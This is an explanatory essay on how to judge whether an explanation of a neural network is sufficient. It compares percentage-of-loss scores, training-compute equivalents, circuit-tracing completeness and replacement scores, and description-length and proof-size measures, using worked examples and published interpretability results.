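# Measuring whether an explanation of a neural network is sufficient: explanation length, surprise accounting and proof size

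## What would make an explanation of a neural network sufficient?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal workings produce its outputs. Researchers have explained parts of many networks, but they have no agreed way to tell when an explanation is good enough. They usually report the percentage of the network's performance that the explanation recovers, but no theory determines what percentage is enough. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls for ways to validate explanations that do not depend on researchers' intuition and are practical to compute. Three quantities might provide a more principled standard: the length of the explanation, the surprise that remains after it is given, and the size of a proof that the network performs well.

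### A network that returns the largest number

A neural network is a function that turns input numbers into output numbers through a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps. The multipliers are the network's weights, and nobody sets them by hand. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly to lower the loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples.

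Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 very small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has about 8,300 weights and was trained from a different random seed. It computes a score for each of the 64 possible answers and outputs the answer with the highest score. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists of four numbers.

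That figure does not explain why the network works, and neither do the 8,300 weights on their own. A mechanistic explanation is an account of how the weights produce the behaviour, and Gross and colleagues found one for this network. The network has a single attention head, a component that sets how much each item in the list contributes to the output. An item's contribution depends almost entirely on its size, because each step up in value multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. In the list 12, 50, 7, 31, the number 50 therefore gets more than ten billion times the attention of 31. The head then copies whatever it attends to into the output scores, so the largest number gets the highest score. The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only around 0.01% of all lists consist entirely of such numbers.

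Nobody can do anything like this for large models. Paul Christiano, who returned in 2026 to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, gives an example in *returning to arc*. Anyone can test OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on randomly generated maths problems and measure the share it solves, but nobody can predict that share by analysing how the model works.

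ARC also uses prediction of the rate to decide whether something is an explanation. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) equates an explanation of a trained model with "a mechanistic estimate of the model's loss", meaning a number that someone deduces from the model's structure rather than extrapolates from running it on examples. In practice ARC often estimates accuracy instead, since the two are closely related. Such an estimate can be very crude. Without looking at the weights, one could guess that a network with 64 possible answers is right 1 time in 64, or 1.6% of the time. The explanation based on attention and copying raises that estimate to nearly 100%. This criterion depends heavily on the word "mechanistic", which has no formal definition, as one of ARC's researchers acknowledges in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). The working rule given there is never to assume that a model's unchecked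 behaviour resembles the behaviour one has checked.

### True, complete and short

A sufficient explanation of a neural network may need to describe the mechanism correctly, cover enough of the network's behaviour, or be short enough to be more than a restatement of the weights. An explanation can meet any two of these criteria and fail the third.

An explanation can predict a network's outputs accurately and still be false. For example, someone could claim that the network above sorts the list and returns the last entry. This short claim predicts the output on about 99.9% of lists, but nothing in the network sorts. Comparing predictions with outputs will never reveal the error, since a sorter and a network that attends to large numbers give the same answers. Researchers have to intervene inside the network. Gross and colleagues did so to test their own claim that the order of the list is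 irrelevant. They set the part of the attention computation that depends on position to zero, and average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe two research teams that studied the same algorithmic task and proposed contradictory mechanisms for the same model. Both explanations were plausible, but at most one can be right. They argue that without criteria for choosing between explanations, researchers either suspend judgement or rely on taste.

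An explanation can be true and still cover too little to be sufficient. For example, "the attention head copies the numbers it attends to" is short and, with small exceptions, true, but on its own it predicts nothing because it leaves out which numbers the head attends to. The usual percentage scores measure coverage. Loss recovered, for instance, is the share of the gap between a baseline's loss and the network's loss that closes when the explanation is used in place of the network.

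Length matters because the complete list of weights accurately describes the mechanism and covers every output, yet no one would accept it as an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark that a highly complex abstraction of a network has no clear purpose, since the network is already a causal model of itself. Researchers who isolate circuits (the parts of a network responsible for some task) have long used related criteria. A circuit should behave like the whole network, the two should still behave alike after the same parts are removed from both, and the circuit should contain no unnecessary components. These criteria conflict, so a circuit cannot always meet all of them.

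How short an explanation must be depends on who it is for. If it is for a person, a few pages is probably the limit. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) instead allows an explanation, written in some formal language, to be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, provided that an algorithm can take it as input and estimate the network's behaviour from it. An explanation that long could still merely restate the weights, so it has to give the algorithm something that the weights alone do not, and measuring how much it adds requires a unit.

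### Bits, descriptions and proofs

An event of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise. A fair coin landing heads has probability 1/2, so it carries 1 bit. A fair die landing on four has probability 1/6, so it carries log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. An event that was certain to happen carries 0 bits. Surprises from independent events add, so the coin and the die together carry about 3.58 bits.

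Loss often measures this kind of surprise. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss is the average surprise of the token that comes next. We can score the network for largest numbers in the same way. Its loss would be 6 bits per list if it spread its probability evenly over the 64 answers, and about 0.015 bits if it always put 99% on the right answer.

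Description length is the number of bits needed to write something down in a code that writer and reader have agreed on. A list of four numbers between 0 and 63 takes 24 bits in the obvious code, which uses six bits for each number. Regularity allows shorter descriptions. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives the example of a string of 10,000 bits that repeats 0001, which a one-line program can print. The natural code for events of known probability gives an event of probability p a code word of about log₂(1/p) bits, which is also the measure of how surprising the event is. The length of an explanation and the surprise it leaves behind can therefore be added, since both are measured in bits.

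The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the string and then halts. This measure nearly removes the choice of code. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, explain that switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the length by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the string. The length is also never much greater than that of the string itself, because a program can always contain the whole string and print it. But no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string, so someone who has a short description of a network can rarely be sure that no shorter one exists.

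This quantity can be high even when there is little to understand. A string of coin tosses has close to the highest complexity possible for its length, but, as ARC's overview points out, "it's random" covers everything important about it. A network's weights start out random, so a measure of explanation shouldn't require an account of every digit.

The other measure of size, which comes from logic, is the length of a formal proof, counted in symbols or steps. A formal proof is a list of statements in which each one is an axiom or an assumption or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a machine can check it line by line. The relevant theorems have the form "this network's average accuracy is at least b". Proofs of these theorems are almost entirely arithmetic on the weights, so Gross and colleagues approximate proof length by the amount of computation the arithmetic takes.

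### Two explanations that a measure must reject

A lookup table for the largest-number network contains all 16.8 million lists, each with the network's answer. The table reproduces every output, including the mistakes, but doesn't explain why the network favors large numbers. The answers alone take about 100 million bits. This is nearly 400 times the size of a copy of the weights, which reproduces the same outputs in about 270,000 bits, at 32 bits per weight.

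The statement that the network is at least 0% accurate is at the opposite end. It fits on one line and holds for every network. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) describes the same two extremes as a trade-off between a proof's length and its precision. The brute-force proof checks every possible input and establishes the exact accuracy, but it is enormously long. The trivial proof has almost no length, but it establishes only that the accuracy is at least 0%. Any explanation that counts as understanding lies between the two.

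A lookup table would get a perfect score for coverage and an empty statement would get one for brevity, so a measure of sufficiency has to penalize both incompleteness and length. The percentage of loss recovered does not penalize length, so a copy of the network's weights scores 100%.

Statisticians face the same problem when they fit curves to data. For any n points with distinct horizontal positions, some polynomial of degree n − 1 passes through all of them, but it fits the noise too and usually predicts new points badly. A straight line is simple but may miss the pattern. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, balances simplicity against fit. In its simplest form, as Grünwald presents it, one picks the hypothesis that minimises the bits needed to state the hypothesis plus the bits needed to state the data with its help. The polynomial takes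 many bits to state. The straight line takes few, but if it misses the pattern, the data takes many bits to state with its help.

A lookup table can still be a good enough explanation for some networks. Some networks memorise arbitrary facts, and a list of unrelated facts may have no description much shorter than the list. ARC accepts the table as good enough if no other explanation leaves less total surprise. The table fails for the largest-number network because a far shorter explanation exists. So a fixed limit on length, say a tenth of the size of the network, would not work. The limit has to depend on how much structure the network contains, and nobody knows that in advance.

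Someone who has run the network on every list can also cheat by writing "its accuracy is 99.92%", which is short and exactly right but explains nothing. ARC ran into this problem when it first tried to state its criterion formally. It had to change the criterion so that an explanation must help with many questions about the network, not all of which its author can answer beforehand.

### The candidates

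The oldest candidate is description length, from the tradition that Rissanen began. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) applied it to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The paper proposed choosing among autoencoders by how concisely they describe that activity.

ARC proposed surprise accounting, which adds the surprise in the explanation (how often something in it happened to work out) to the surprise that remains in the network's behaviour for someone who has the explanation. Gross and colleagues, with funding from ARC, proposed using the length of a proof, on the idea that someone who understands a network better can prove a tighter bound on its accuracy in fewer steps.

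Since 2025 ARC has mostly worked towards a different standard, which considers accuracy and the amount of computation used, but not the explanation's length in bits. An estimate deduced from the weights should be at least as accurate as one obtained by using the same amount of computation to run the network on random inputs and average the results. ARC generally considers this standard easier to meet than full understanding as surprise accounting defines it.

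## How do percentage-of-loss scores work, and why do they set no threshold?

Loss recovered combines three losses that researchers measure on the same data. L_network is the loss of the intact network. L_explained is the loss when the explanation takes the place of the part of the network it is supposed to explain. L_baseline is the loss when something uninformative takes that place. The score is

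(L_baseline − L_explained) / (L_baseline − L_network)

An explanation that does as well as the network scores 100%, and one that does only as well as the baseline scores 0%. The score is negative if the explanation does worse than the baseline, and above 100% if it does better than the network. The unit of loss cancels out of the ratio, so it doesn't affect the score. Most papers measure loss in nats (about 1.44 bits each), and the losses below are also in nats.

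### How an explanation takes the network's place

A sparse autoencoder uses the features in its dictionary to approximate an activation, the list of numbers that a network passes from one layer to the next for each token. To score the autoencoder, researchers run the language model three times on the same text, such as the 1,000 passages of 128 tokens used in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). The first run leaves the model intact. The second replaces the activation at one layer with the autoencoder's approximation, and the resulting loss is L_explained. The third replaces that activation with zeros, and the resulting loss is L_baseline. *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of tests for autoencoders, and *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) define the score in the same way.

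This procedure tests the features but not people's interpretations of them. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers, and at first mislabelled many features. For example, they thought one feature detected sums ending in 5, when it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Such a mistake doesn't change a loss score, because the calculation never uses the labels.

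For a circuit, researchers switch off everything outside it and measure how well the circuit alone performs the task. According to *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, the usual criterion is that the gap in performance between the circuit and the whole network should be small, "for some definition of small". The result also depends on how they switch a component off. They can set its output to zero, to its average over the dataset, or to its output on another, randomly chosen input. Suppose a network normally uses parts 1 and 2, but part 3 takes over whenever part 2 outputs zero. Zeroing part 2 barely changes the loss, so part 2 looks irrelevant. Replacing its output with the one it gives on another input feeds the network wrong information, and the loss rises.

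In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built a general test on such swaps, called causal scrubbing. The explanation has to be a formal hypothesis that matches parts of the network to steps in a simpler computation. Any such hypothesis implies that some swaps are harmless. For example, if the attention head in the largest-number network passes on only the largest number, its output on 12, 50, 7, 31 can be replaced with its output on 50, 3, 20, 8. The algorithm makes random swaps of every kind the hypothesis permits, then measures the loss. For the baseline, Redwood shuffled the correct answers among the inputs, so that the network's guesses were unrelated to the answers they were scored against.

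### The baseline changes the score

In an invented example, the network's loss is 3.0 nats and the explained loss is 3.2. The score is 6.8/7, or 97%, against a baseline of 10, perhaps from zeroing a layer. It falls to 95% against a baseline of 7, perhaps from guessing tokens by their frequency, and to 90% against a baseline of 5, perhaps from a table of which tokens tend to follow which. The explanation and the 0.2 nats it fails to account for are the same in all three cases.

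Autoencoder scores commonly use a baseline in which the language model's main activations are set to zero. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out that this raises the loss so much that even a very poor explanation scores well. *Dmitry's Koan*, a blog post on precision in interpretability, gives an extreme case. If the baseline for a Llama model with 80 billion weights is an untrained network, a table of which tokens follow each sequence of two or three others "explains" almost all of the model's loss. Yet the table predicts text worse than GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model.

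Redwood's baseline has a similar problem. In one experiment on a small network that checks whether parentheses balance, the final explanation recovered 72% of the loss and left a loss of 1.22. About 26% of the sequences in the dataset balance, so always predicting a 26% chance would give a loss of 0.57. Against that baseline, the explanation's score would be negative. The explanation would still have some value. The scrubbed network is still very confident, and confident errors raise the loss sharply, so its outputs can carry a lot of information about the right answer and still have a higher loss than a constant guess.

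Variance explained, another common percentage, has the same fault. It measures how closely an autoencoder's approximation matches the activation itself. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines a vision model in which a single direction accounts for 96% of the variance in the activations. One autoencoder left only 1.3% of the total variance unexplained, but 34% of the variance outside that direction. For a second autoencoder, in a version of the model where no direction dominates, the corresponding figures were 43% and 44%. The second autoencoder is therefore more than 30 times worse than the first by total variance, but about 1.3 times worse when the dominant direction is excluded.

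### Converting loss into training compute

Gao and colleagues proposed a different scale, the amount of compute needed to train a language model to the same loss as the explanation. They trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. It recovered 98.2% of the loss with zeroing as the baseline. But GPT-4 with the autoencoder inserted predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

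The figures differ so much because loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later on. Suppose, in another invented example, that loss follows the scaling law L = 1.7 + 1.3·C^(−0.05), where C is compute relative to the network's own. At C = 1 the loss is 3.0. A loss of 3.2 requires C^(−0.05) to be 1.5/1.3, or about 1.15, so C is about 0.06. The explanation that scored 97%, 95% or 90% above therefore has the same loss as a network trained with about 6% of the compute. Even a score of 99% against the baseline of 10 would correspond to only about 35% of the compute.

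*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports the most detailed later figures. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues trained a language model with 67 million weights and split its weight matrices into simple pieces, about 10,000 of which do anything. Their method gives every piece an importance between 0 and 1 for each token, and about 205 pieces matter per token on average. They then measured the loss with various sets of pieces switched on and found when the model had reached the same loss during training.

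| Pieces left on | Loss | Training compute recovered | Loss recovered, uniform-guess baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole model | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% | 99.9% |
| Less important pieces turned down at random | 2.84 | 26.9% | 98.4% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% | 97.2% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% | 96.2% |

The last column is calculated from their losses. Its baseline is 10.83, the loss from spreading probability evenly over the model's 50,277 possible tokens. On this scale, results ranging from 8% to 82% of the compute all score between 96% and 100%.

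Bushnaq and colleagues know of only one other published figure of this kind, OpenAI's 10%. Their own result looks better, since they replaced nearly the whole model and OpenAI replaced the activations at a single layer. They caution that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute about equally well. The methods also differ and may give different figures, because OpenAI estimated the compute needed to train a comparable model, while Bushnaq and colleagues used checkpoints from a single training run. The result depends heavily on the steepness of the curve as well. If the exponent in the invented law were −0.1, the same loss of 3.2 would correspond to 24% of the compute instead of 6%.

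Compute is still a better scale than loss recovered for most purposes. It compares the explanation with the model's actual training instead of an arbitrary baseline, and it separates explanations that would all score in the high nineties on loss recovered. But the scale gives no reason to call an explanation sufficient at 50% of the compute, or at 90%.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Anthropic's circuit tracing explains one output on one prompt and has its own percentage scores. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate a network's MLP layers (the blocks of neurons that alternate with attention). When the largest transcoder replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer language model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on about half of the test prompts. To study a single prompt, the researchers add the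 transcoder's errors back in, so that the result matches the original model exactly. They then draw a graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the candidate outputs. Each edge is weighted by the direct effect of one node on another.

The scores measure how much of this graph depends on errors. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines completeness as the fraction of the nodes' inputs that come from features or tokens rather than errors, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. It defines replacement as the fraction of the influence on the output that traces all the way back to the prompt through features.

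In a simple example, a graph has one feature. The output gets 80% of its input from the feature and 20% from an error node. The feature gets half of its input from the prompt and half from another error node. The share of influence that traces back to the prompt is 0.8 × 0.5, so the replacement score is 0.40. The completeness score is a weighted average of the share of each node's input that doesn't come from errors. The output has weight 1 and the feature has weight 0.8, so the score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5)/1.8, or about 0.67. In a real graph, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute size of each edge, scale each node's inputs to sum to 1, and put the results in a matrix A. The sum A + A² + A³ + …, which equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I, adds up the influence along paths of every length.

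The two scores can separate the same methods by very different margins. In a representative pair of graphs for one prompt, cross-layer transcoders had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, while transcoders that each handle a single layer had 0.78 and 0.37. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports a completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 on both GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Its models and prompts differ from Anthropic's, so these numbers don't show that its transcoders are better. Prompt length alone may affect the scores. In tests on 300 conversations, *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* found that both scores rose as the conversations got longer, for reasons that are still unclear.

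These percentages don't cover why the model attended where it did, because circuit tracing takes the model's attention as given. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that was active on the correct option, but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. That omission produces no error node, so it lowers neither score.

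### Errors that cancel

Loss recovered compares two averages, and very different behaviour can produce the same average. Suppose a network's loss is 2 on half of all texts and 4 on the other half. An explanation that leads to a loss of 4 on the first half and 2 on the second scores 100%, although it gives the wrong loss on every text. Researchers who tested causal scrubbing constructed false hypotheses that passed in this way. The swaps made the network better on some inputs and worse on others, and 100% of the loss was recovered.

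Redwood chose averages because some of what a network does is noise, and if a measure required a match on every input, the explanation would have to cover the noise too. Redwood applies the same reasoning to neurons that carry two features at once, where the features interfere with each other and cause small errors. Causal scrubbing may swap in the interference from another input, which moves the errors to the wrong inputs but keeps their average size. Redwood counts this as a success, provided the errors have no structure. If the network partly compensates for them, the explanation has to include the compensation or it won't recover the true loss.

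A per-token comparison avoids the problem. KL divergence measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another, and it is never negative, so a large error on one token can't offset an error on another. Gao and colleagues and Bushnaq and colleagues both report it alongside loss. Bushnaq and colleagues also used it in a much harsher test, in which they searched for the most damaging way to switch off pieces that their method had rated unimportant. The divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25.3 after 160. They doubt that an explanation should have to withstand every such attack, so with this measure, too, someone must decide how hard to search and how much divergence to allow.

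### What the scores are good for

Percentage scores are easy to compute. The autoencoder procedure above takes three runs over 128,000 tokens and no human judgement, and OpenAI was able to use it on GPT-4. Projects of the current size would be hard to evaluate otherwise. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion weights, and these have too many features to check by hand.

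The scores also work reasonably well for ranking methods on one model. If L_baseline and L_network stay fixed, the score rises linearly as L_explained falls, so two autoencoders for the same layer rank in the same order under any baseline above the network's loss. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) provides some evidence that reconstruction measures can pick up small differences. Chanin trained four variants of one autoencoder design from three random seeds each and computed 34 metrics. Only seven distinguished differences between the variants from random variation with any confidence, and four of those were the core measures of reconstruction. Most tests aimed more directly at feature quality were too noisy.

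But a precise metric can still measure the wrong thing, as Chanin acknowledges. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose dictionaries could move only slightly from their random starting points. The restricted versions came close to the fully trained ones on loss, and sometimes beat them. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a loss recovered of 0.995 for an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens and 0.997 for one trained on 500 million. According to its subtitle, similar behaviour doesn't guarantee that the same features will turn up again. *SAEBench* describes the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating autoencoders, which seems true of loss scores in general. A low score is a good reason to reject an explanation as incomplete, but a high score doesn't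 establish that the explanation is correct.

### Size, and where to stop

None of these scores takes the size of the explanation into account, which is why a copy of the weights gets a perfect score. Autoencoders have a less obvious version of the same problem. Researchers usually report how many features are active at a time, but that number leaves out the size of the dictionary, and so the information needed to specify which features are active. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with an unlimited dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature, by acting as a lookup table with a separate feature for every possible activation.

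For the same reason, Gao and colleagues consider it unfair to compare reconstruction error between dictionaries of different sizes. A bigger dictionary makes a low error easier to achieve, even if its features are no more informative.

100% is not a sensible target for a percentage-of-loss score. *Dmitry's Koan* argues that networks use spare capacity to memorise individual training examples, each of which lowers the loss a little. Measuring loss on new text doesn't completely solve this problem. A passage of obscure fan fiction that has been posted online a few dozen times can appear in both the training text and the test text, so a mechanism that memorises it counts as generalisation. Few people would want an explanation of a language model to cover every such passage. But the last few per cent might also contain a rare behaviour that matters more than everything else in the average, and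 the score gives a nat of loss from that behaviour the same weight as a nat from memorised text.

The post suggests stating the precision of a result by finding a weaker version of the model that has the chosen loss, such as an earlier checkpoint, and repeating the experiment on it. This describes more clearly what level of performance an explanation applies to, but it doesn't determine what level is enough.

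In practice, researchers choose convenient cut-offs. When they simplify the graphs from circuit tracing, they keep the most influential nodes until these account for some share of the total influence. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) keeps 80% for nodes and 98% for edges. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses 95% by default when it selects features. Ameisen and colleagues use 80% for nodes by default. For a single prompt, they show that a cut-off of 95% leaves 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87, 80% leaves 55 nodes and 0.70, and 70% leaves 27 nodes and 0.58. They say they don't treat such metrics as fundamental quantities to optimise. A percentage score doesn't include a rule for trading an explanation's size against what it covers, so it can't determine whether the 181 extra nodes at 95% are worth 0.17 of completeness.

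## Can the length of an explanation be measured in bits?

Yes, once someone chooses a code. Description length puts an explanation's size and its errors in the same unit. The simplest version of the minimum description length principle, the two-part code, gives an explanation the score

L(explanation) + L(data given explanation)

Both lengths are in bits, and the second consists mostly of corrections to the explanation's errors. A longer explanation is worthwhile if each extra bit removes more than one bit of correction.

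### Vagueness and padding

One string in Grünwald's tutorial is 10,000 bits long and has about four times as many zeros as ones. Stating that each bit is a one with probability 0.20 takes about 7 bits, enough to give the probability to two decimal places. Encoding the string then takes 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) + 0.8 × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.72 bits per symbol, so the hypothesis and the string together take about 7,226 bits. A vaguer hypothesis, that the string contains zeros and ones, takes almost no bits to state but leaves all 10,000 bits to send. Giving the probability to 30 decimal places is unnecessary, because it takes about 100 bits and shortens the encoded string by about 1 bit at most.

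We can do the same sum for the network that returns the largest of four numbers. "It returns the largest number" takes perhaps a few hundred bits. At 99.92% accuracy, the network gets about 13,400 of the 16.8 million lists wrong. If its mistakes follow no pattern, identifying these lists takes about 157,000 bits, and recording the network's wrong answers takes another 80,000. The total is about 240,000 bits, compared with 100 million for the lookup table and 270,000 for a copy of the weights. Nearly all of this comes from the mistakes, so an explanation of when the network fails could take thousands of bits and still lower the total.

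### The bit count of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation by listing the active features and their strengths. Suppose 50 features out of 16,384 are active and each strength takes 8 bits. Naming a feature takes log₂ 16,384 = 14 bits, so the list takes 50 × (14 + 8) = 1,100 bits. Because the order of the list doesn't matter, a code for unordered sets saves log₂(50!), or about 214 bits, which leaves about 886 bits. If the activation has 768 numbers, writing them out directly at 8 bits each takes 6,144 bits.

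Anyone who receives the list also needs the dictionary. Each feature is a direction given by 768 numbers. At 8 bits per number, the dictionary takes about 100 million bits. The autoencoder saves about 5,260 bits per token, so the total savings exceed the size of the dictionary after about 19,000 tokens. Over a million tokens, the dictionary adds only about 100 bits per token.

The comparison so far is unfair because the autoencoder only approximates the dense vector. *Interpretability as Compression* gives figures for a real autoencoder on GPT-2, with 65 active features out of 25,000 at 7 bits each. The list of active features takes 1,405 bits and the dense vector takes 5,376, but the autoencoder explains only 93% of the variance. Recovering the dense vector also requires encoding the errors. If we treat the activations and the errors as normally distributed with the same spread in every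 direction, the errors are about a quarter of the size of the activations. Each of the 768 errors then takes only about 1.9 bits less than the 7 bits for an original number, so the errors add about 3,900 bits. This brings the total to about 5,300 bits, or 5,000 with the unordered code, and removes most of the saving. This is only a rough estimate, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

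### Choosing an autoencoder by description length

In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey set a tolerance for the remaining error instead of counting it in bits. They train a set of autoencoders that meet the tolerance, round the feature strengths as coarsely as it allows, and pick the autoencoder whose activations take the fewest bits.

They tried this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, with a mean squared error of 0.015 and about 5 bits per strength. Autoencoders with small dictionaries and many active features learned small sections of digits. Those with large dictionaries and few active features learned something close to whole digits from the dataset. An autoencoder between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits share. This is encouraging, but the researchers judged the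 features by eye, and reusable parts are unusually easy to see in these images.

Counting bits can also favour a different dictionary from counting active entries. Suppose features A and B are each present 10% of the time, independently. With one dictionary entry for each, an average of 0.20 entries are active and it takes 0.938 bits to say which. Using three entries, for A alone, B alone and both together, lowers the average to 0.19 but raises the description length to 0.954 bits. Training for sparsity therefore encourages a split that makes the description longer. If A and B usually occur together (both 9% of the time, and each alone 1%), the three entries take only 0.598 bits, so the split makes the description shorter.

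The procedure leaves out the bits needed to describe the dictionary, on the grounds that their number stays fixed while the bits needed for the activations grow with the data. This reasoning fails for a lookup table, whose dictionary grows too. The paper considers a table with an entry for every possible passage of 128 tokens. By the paper's formula, naming an entry and its strength takes about 2,000 bits (the printed figure, 13,993, comes from multiplying two terms that the formula adds). But a table with entries only for the activations in a billion-token dataset needs 30 bits to name the right one, far fewer than 1,405. Its description is longer only if the dictionary is counted, at 5,376 bits per entry.

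### Splitting up the weights

Autoencoders describe a network's activations, not the computation that produces them. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that the weights are a natural place to look for a network's mechanisms, because training stores them there. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) split a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. They aim for components that are each as simple as possible, with as few as possible needed for any one input.

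They measure simplicity by rank. A rank-one matrix reads a single direction of its input and writes to a single direction of its output, and a component's rank is the number of such pieces it takes to build it. The description length for one input is the sum, over the active components, of

log₂ C + α × rank

where C is the number of components and α is the number of bits of precision. With 1,024 components and α = 8, two rank-one pieces that are always active together cost 2 × (10 + 8) = 36 bits as separate components but 10 + 2 × 8 = 26 bits as one. Merging is a bad idea if the network usually needs only one of them, because that input then costs 26 bits instead of 18. So α sets the resolution. At α = 0 everything merges and the "decomposition" is just the whole network, while a very large α breaks everything into rank-one pieces.

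Training can't minimise this formula directly, so Braun and colleagues minimised a smooth approximation. They recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks with small errors. On a fourth network, which they had built by hand, small changes to the training settings caused large differences, and they show a hand-picked run. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made the method more stable and reduced the compute it needs. It uses only rank-one pieces and learns which of them matter for each input by turning the others down at random. This worked on toy networks where the earlier method had performed poorly.

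In 2026 Bushnaq and colleagues extended the approach to the language model with 67 million weights, where about 205 of 9,972 pieces matter per token. Specifying which 205 takes about 1,440 bits if their order is ignored. The full set of pieces contains between 15 and 38 million numbers, depending on which matrices the pieces belong to, while the matrices contain about 28 million. The decomposition therefore may not shorten the description of the whole network, but it does shorten the description of the part used on any one token, to between 1% and 3% of the size of the matrices. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) saves compute by recovering only the mechanisms that a model uses on a chosen set of data.

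These counts still leave out part of the explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a short description of the weights in use doesn't fully describe the computation, which also depends on how the pieces interact in the network's nonlinear steps. They have no general measure of how simple a piece's computation is. Their graphs show how strongly one piece influences another, but don't contain enough information to calculate the model's output.

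### Circuit size at a fixed loss

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead trained networks to have small circuits. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, leaving about 1 in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens, such as a single or double quotation mark to close a string.

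"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" looks for the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15 on each task when everything outside the circuit is fixed at its average value. It measures size by the number of edges, meaning nonzero weights. Fixing the loss keeps the second term of the two-part code roughly constant, so circuits can be compared on size alone. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models that predict code equally well.

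The circuit that closes strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Another circuit decides whether to close one bracket or two at the end of a list. Gao and colleagues found that it averages a signal for open brackets over the whole context, and predicted that a long enough list would dilute the signal and cause an error. Long lists did cause errors in both the circuit and the full model, and also in dense models of similar ability. This successful prediction is better evidence of understanding than the edge count. But the explanation covers only one task. The bracket circuit uses 4 edges, while its components have 283 edges to the rest of the network.

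An edge count also only approximates a length in bits. When 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, it takes about 11 bits to specify the position of each nonzero weight, plus the bits for its value. Each position takes more bits as the network gets sparser. Gao and colleagues themselves call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be interpreted one at a time, which isn't true of dense models. A small circuit in a sparse network is therefore weak evidence of how short an explanation of an ordinary network could be. OpenAI has tried training sparse models to mirror existing dense ones, but those results are preliminary.

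### Dependence on the code

The most obvious objection to these numbers is that they depend on the choice of code. At 32 bits per weight, a copy of the largest-number network is slightly longer than "it returns the largest number" plus corrections. If the network gives the same answers with its weights rounded to 16 bits, the copy takes only about 133,000 bits, which makes it much shorter than the explanation plus corrections.

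The number of bits used to record each feature's strength can change how autoencoders rank. Suppose one autoencoder has 40 active features out of 1,048,576 and another has 50 out of 16,384. At 4 bits per strength, listing the active features and their strengths takes 960 bits for the first and 900 for the second. At 12 bits, it takes 1,280 and 1,300, so the first now has the shorter list.

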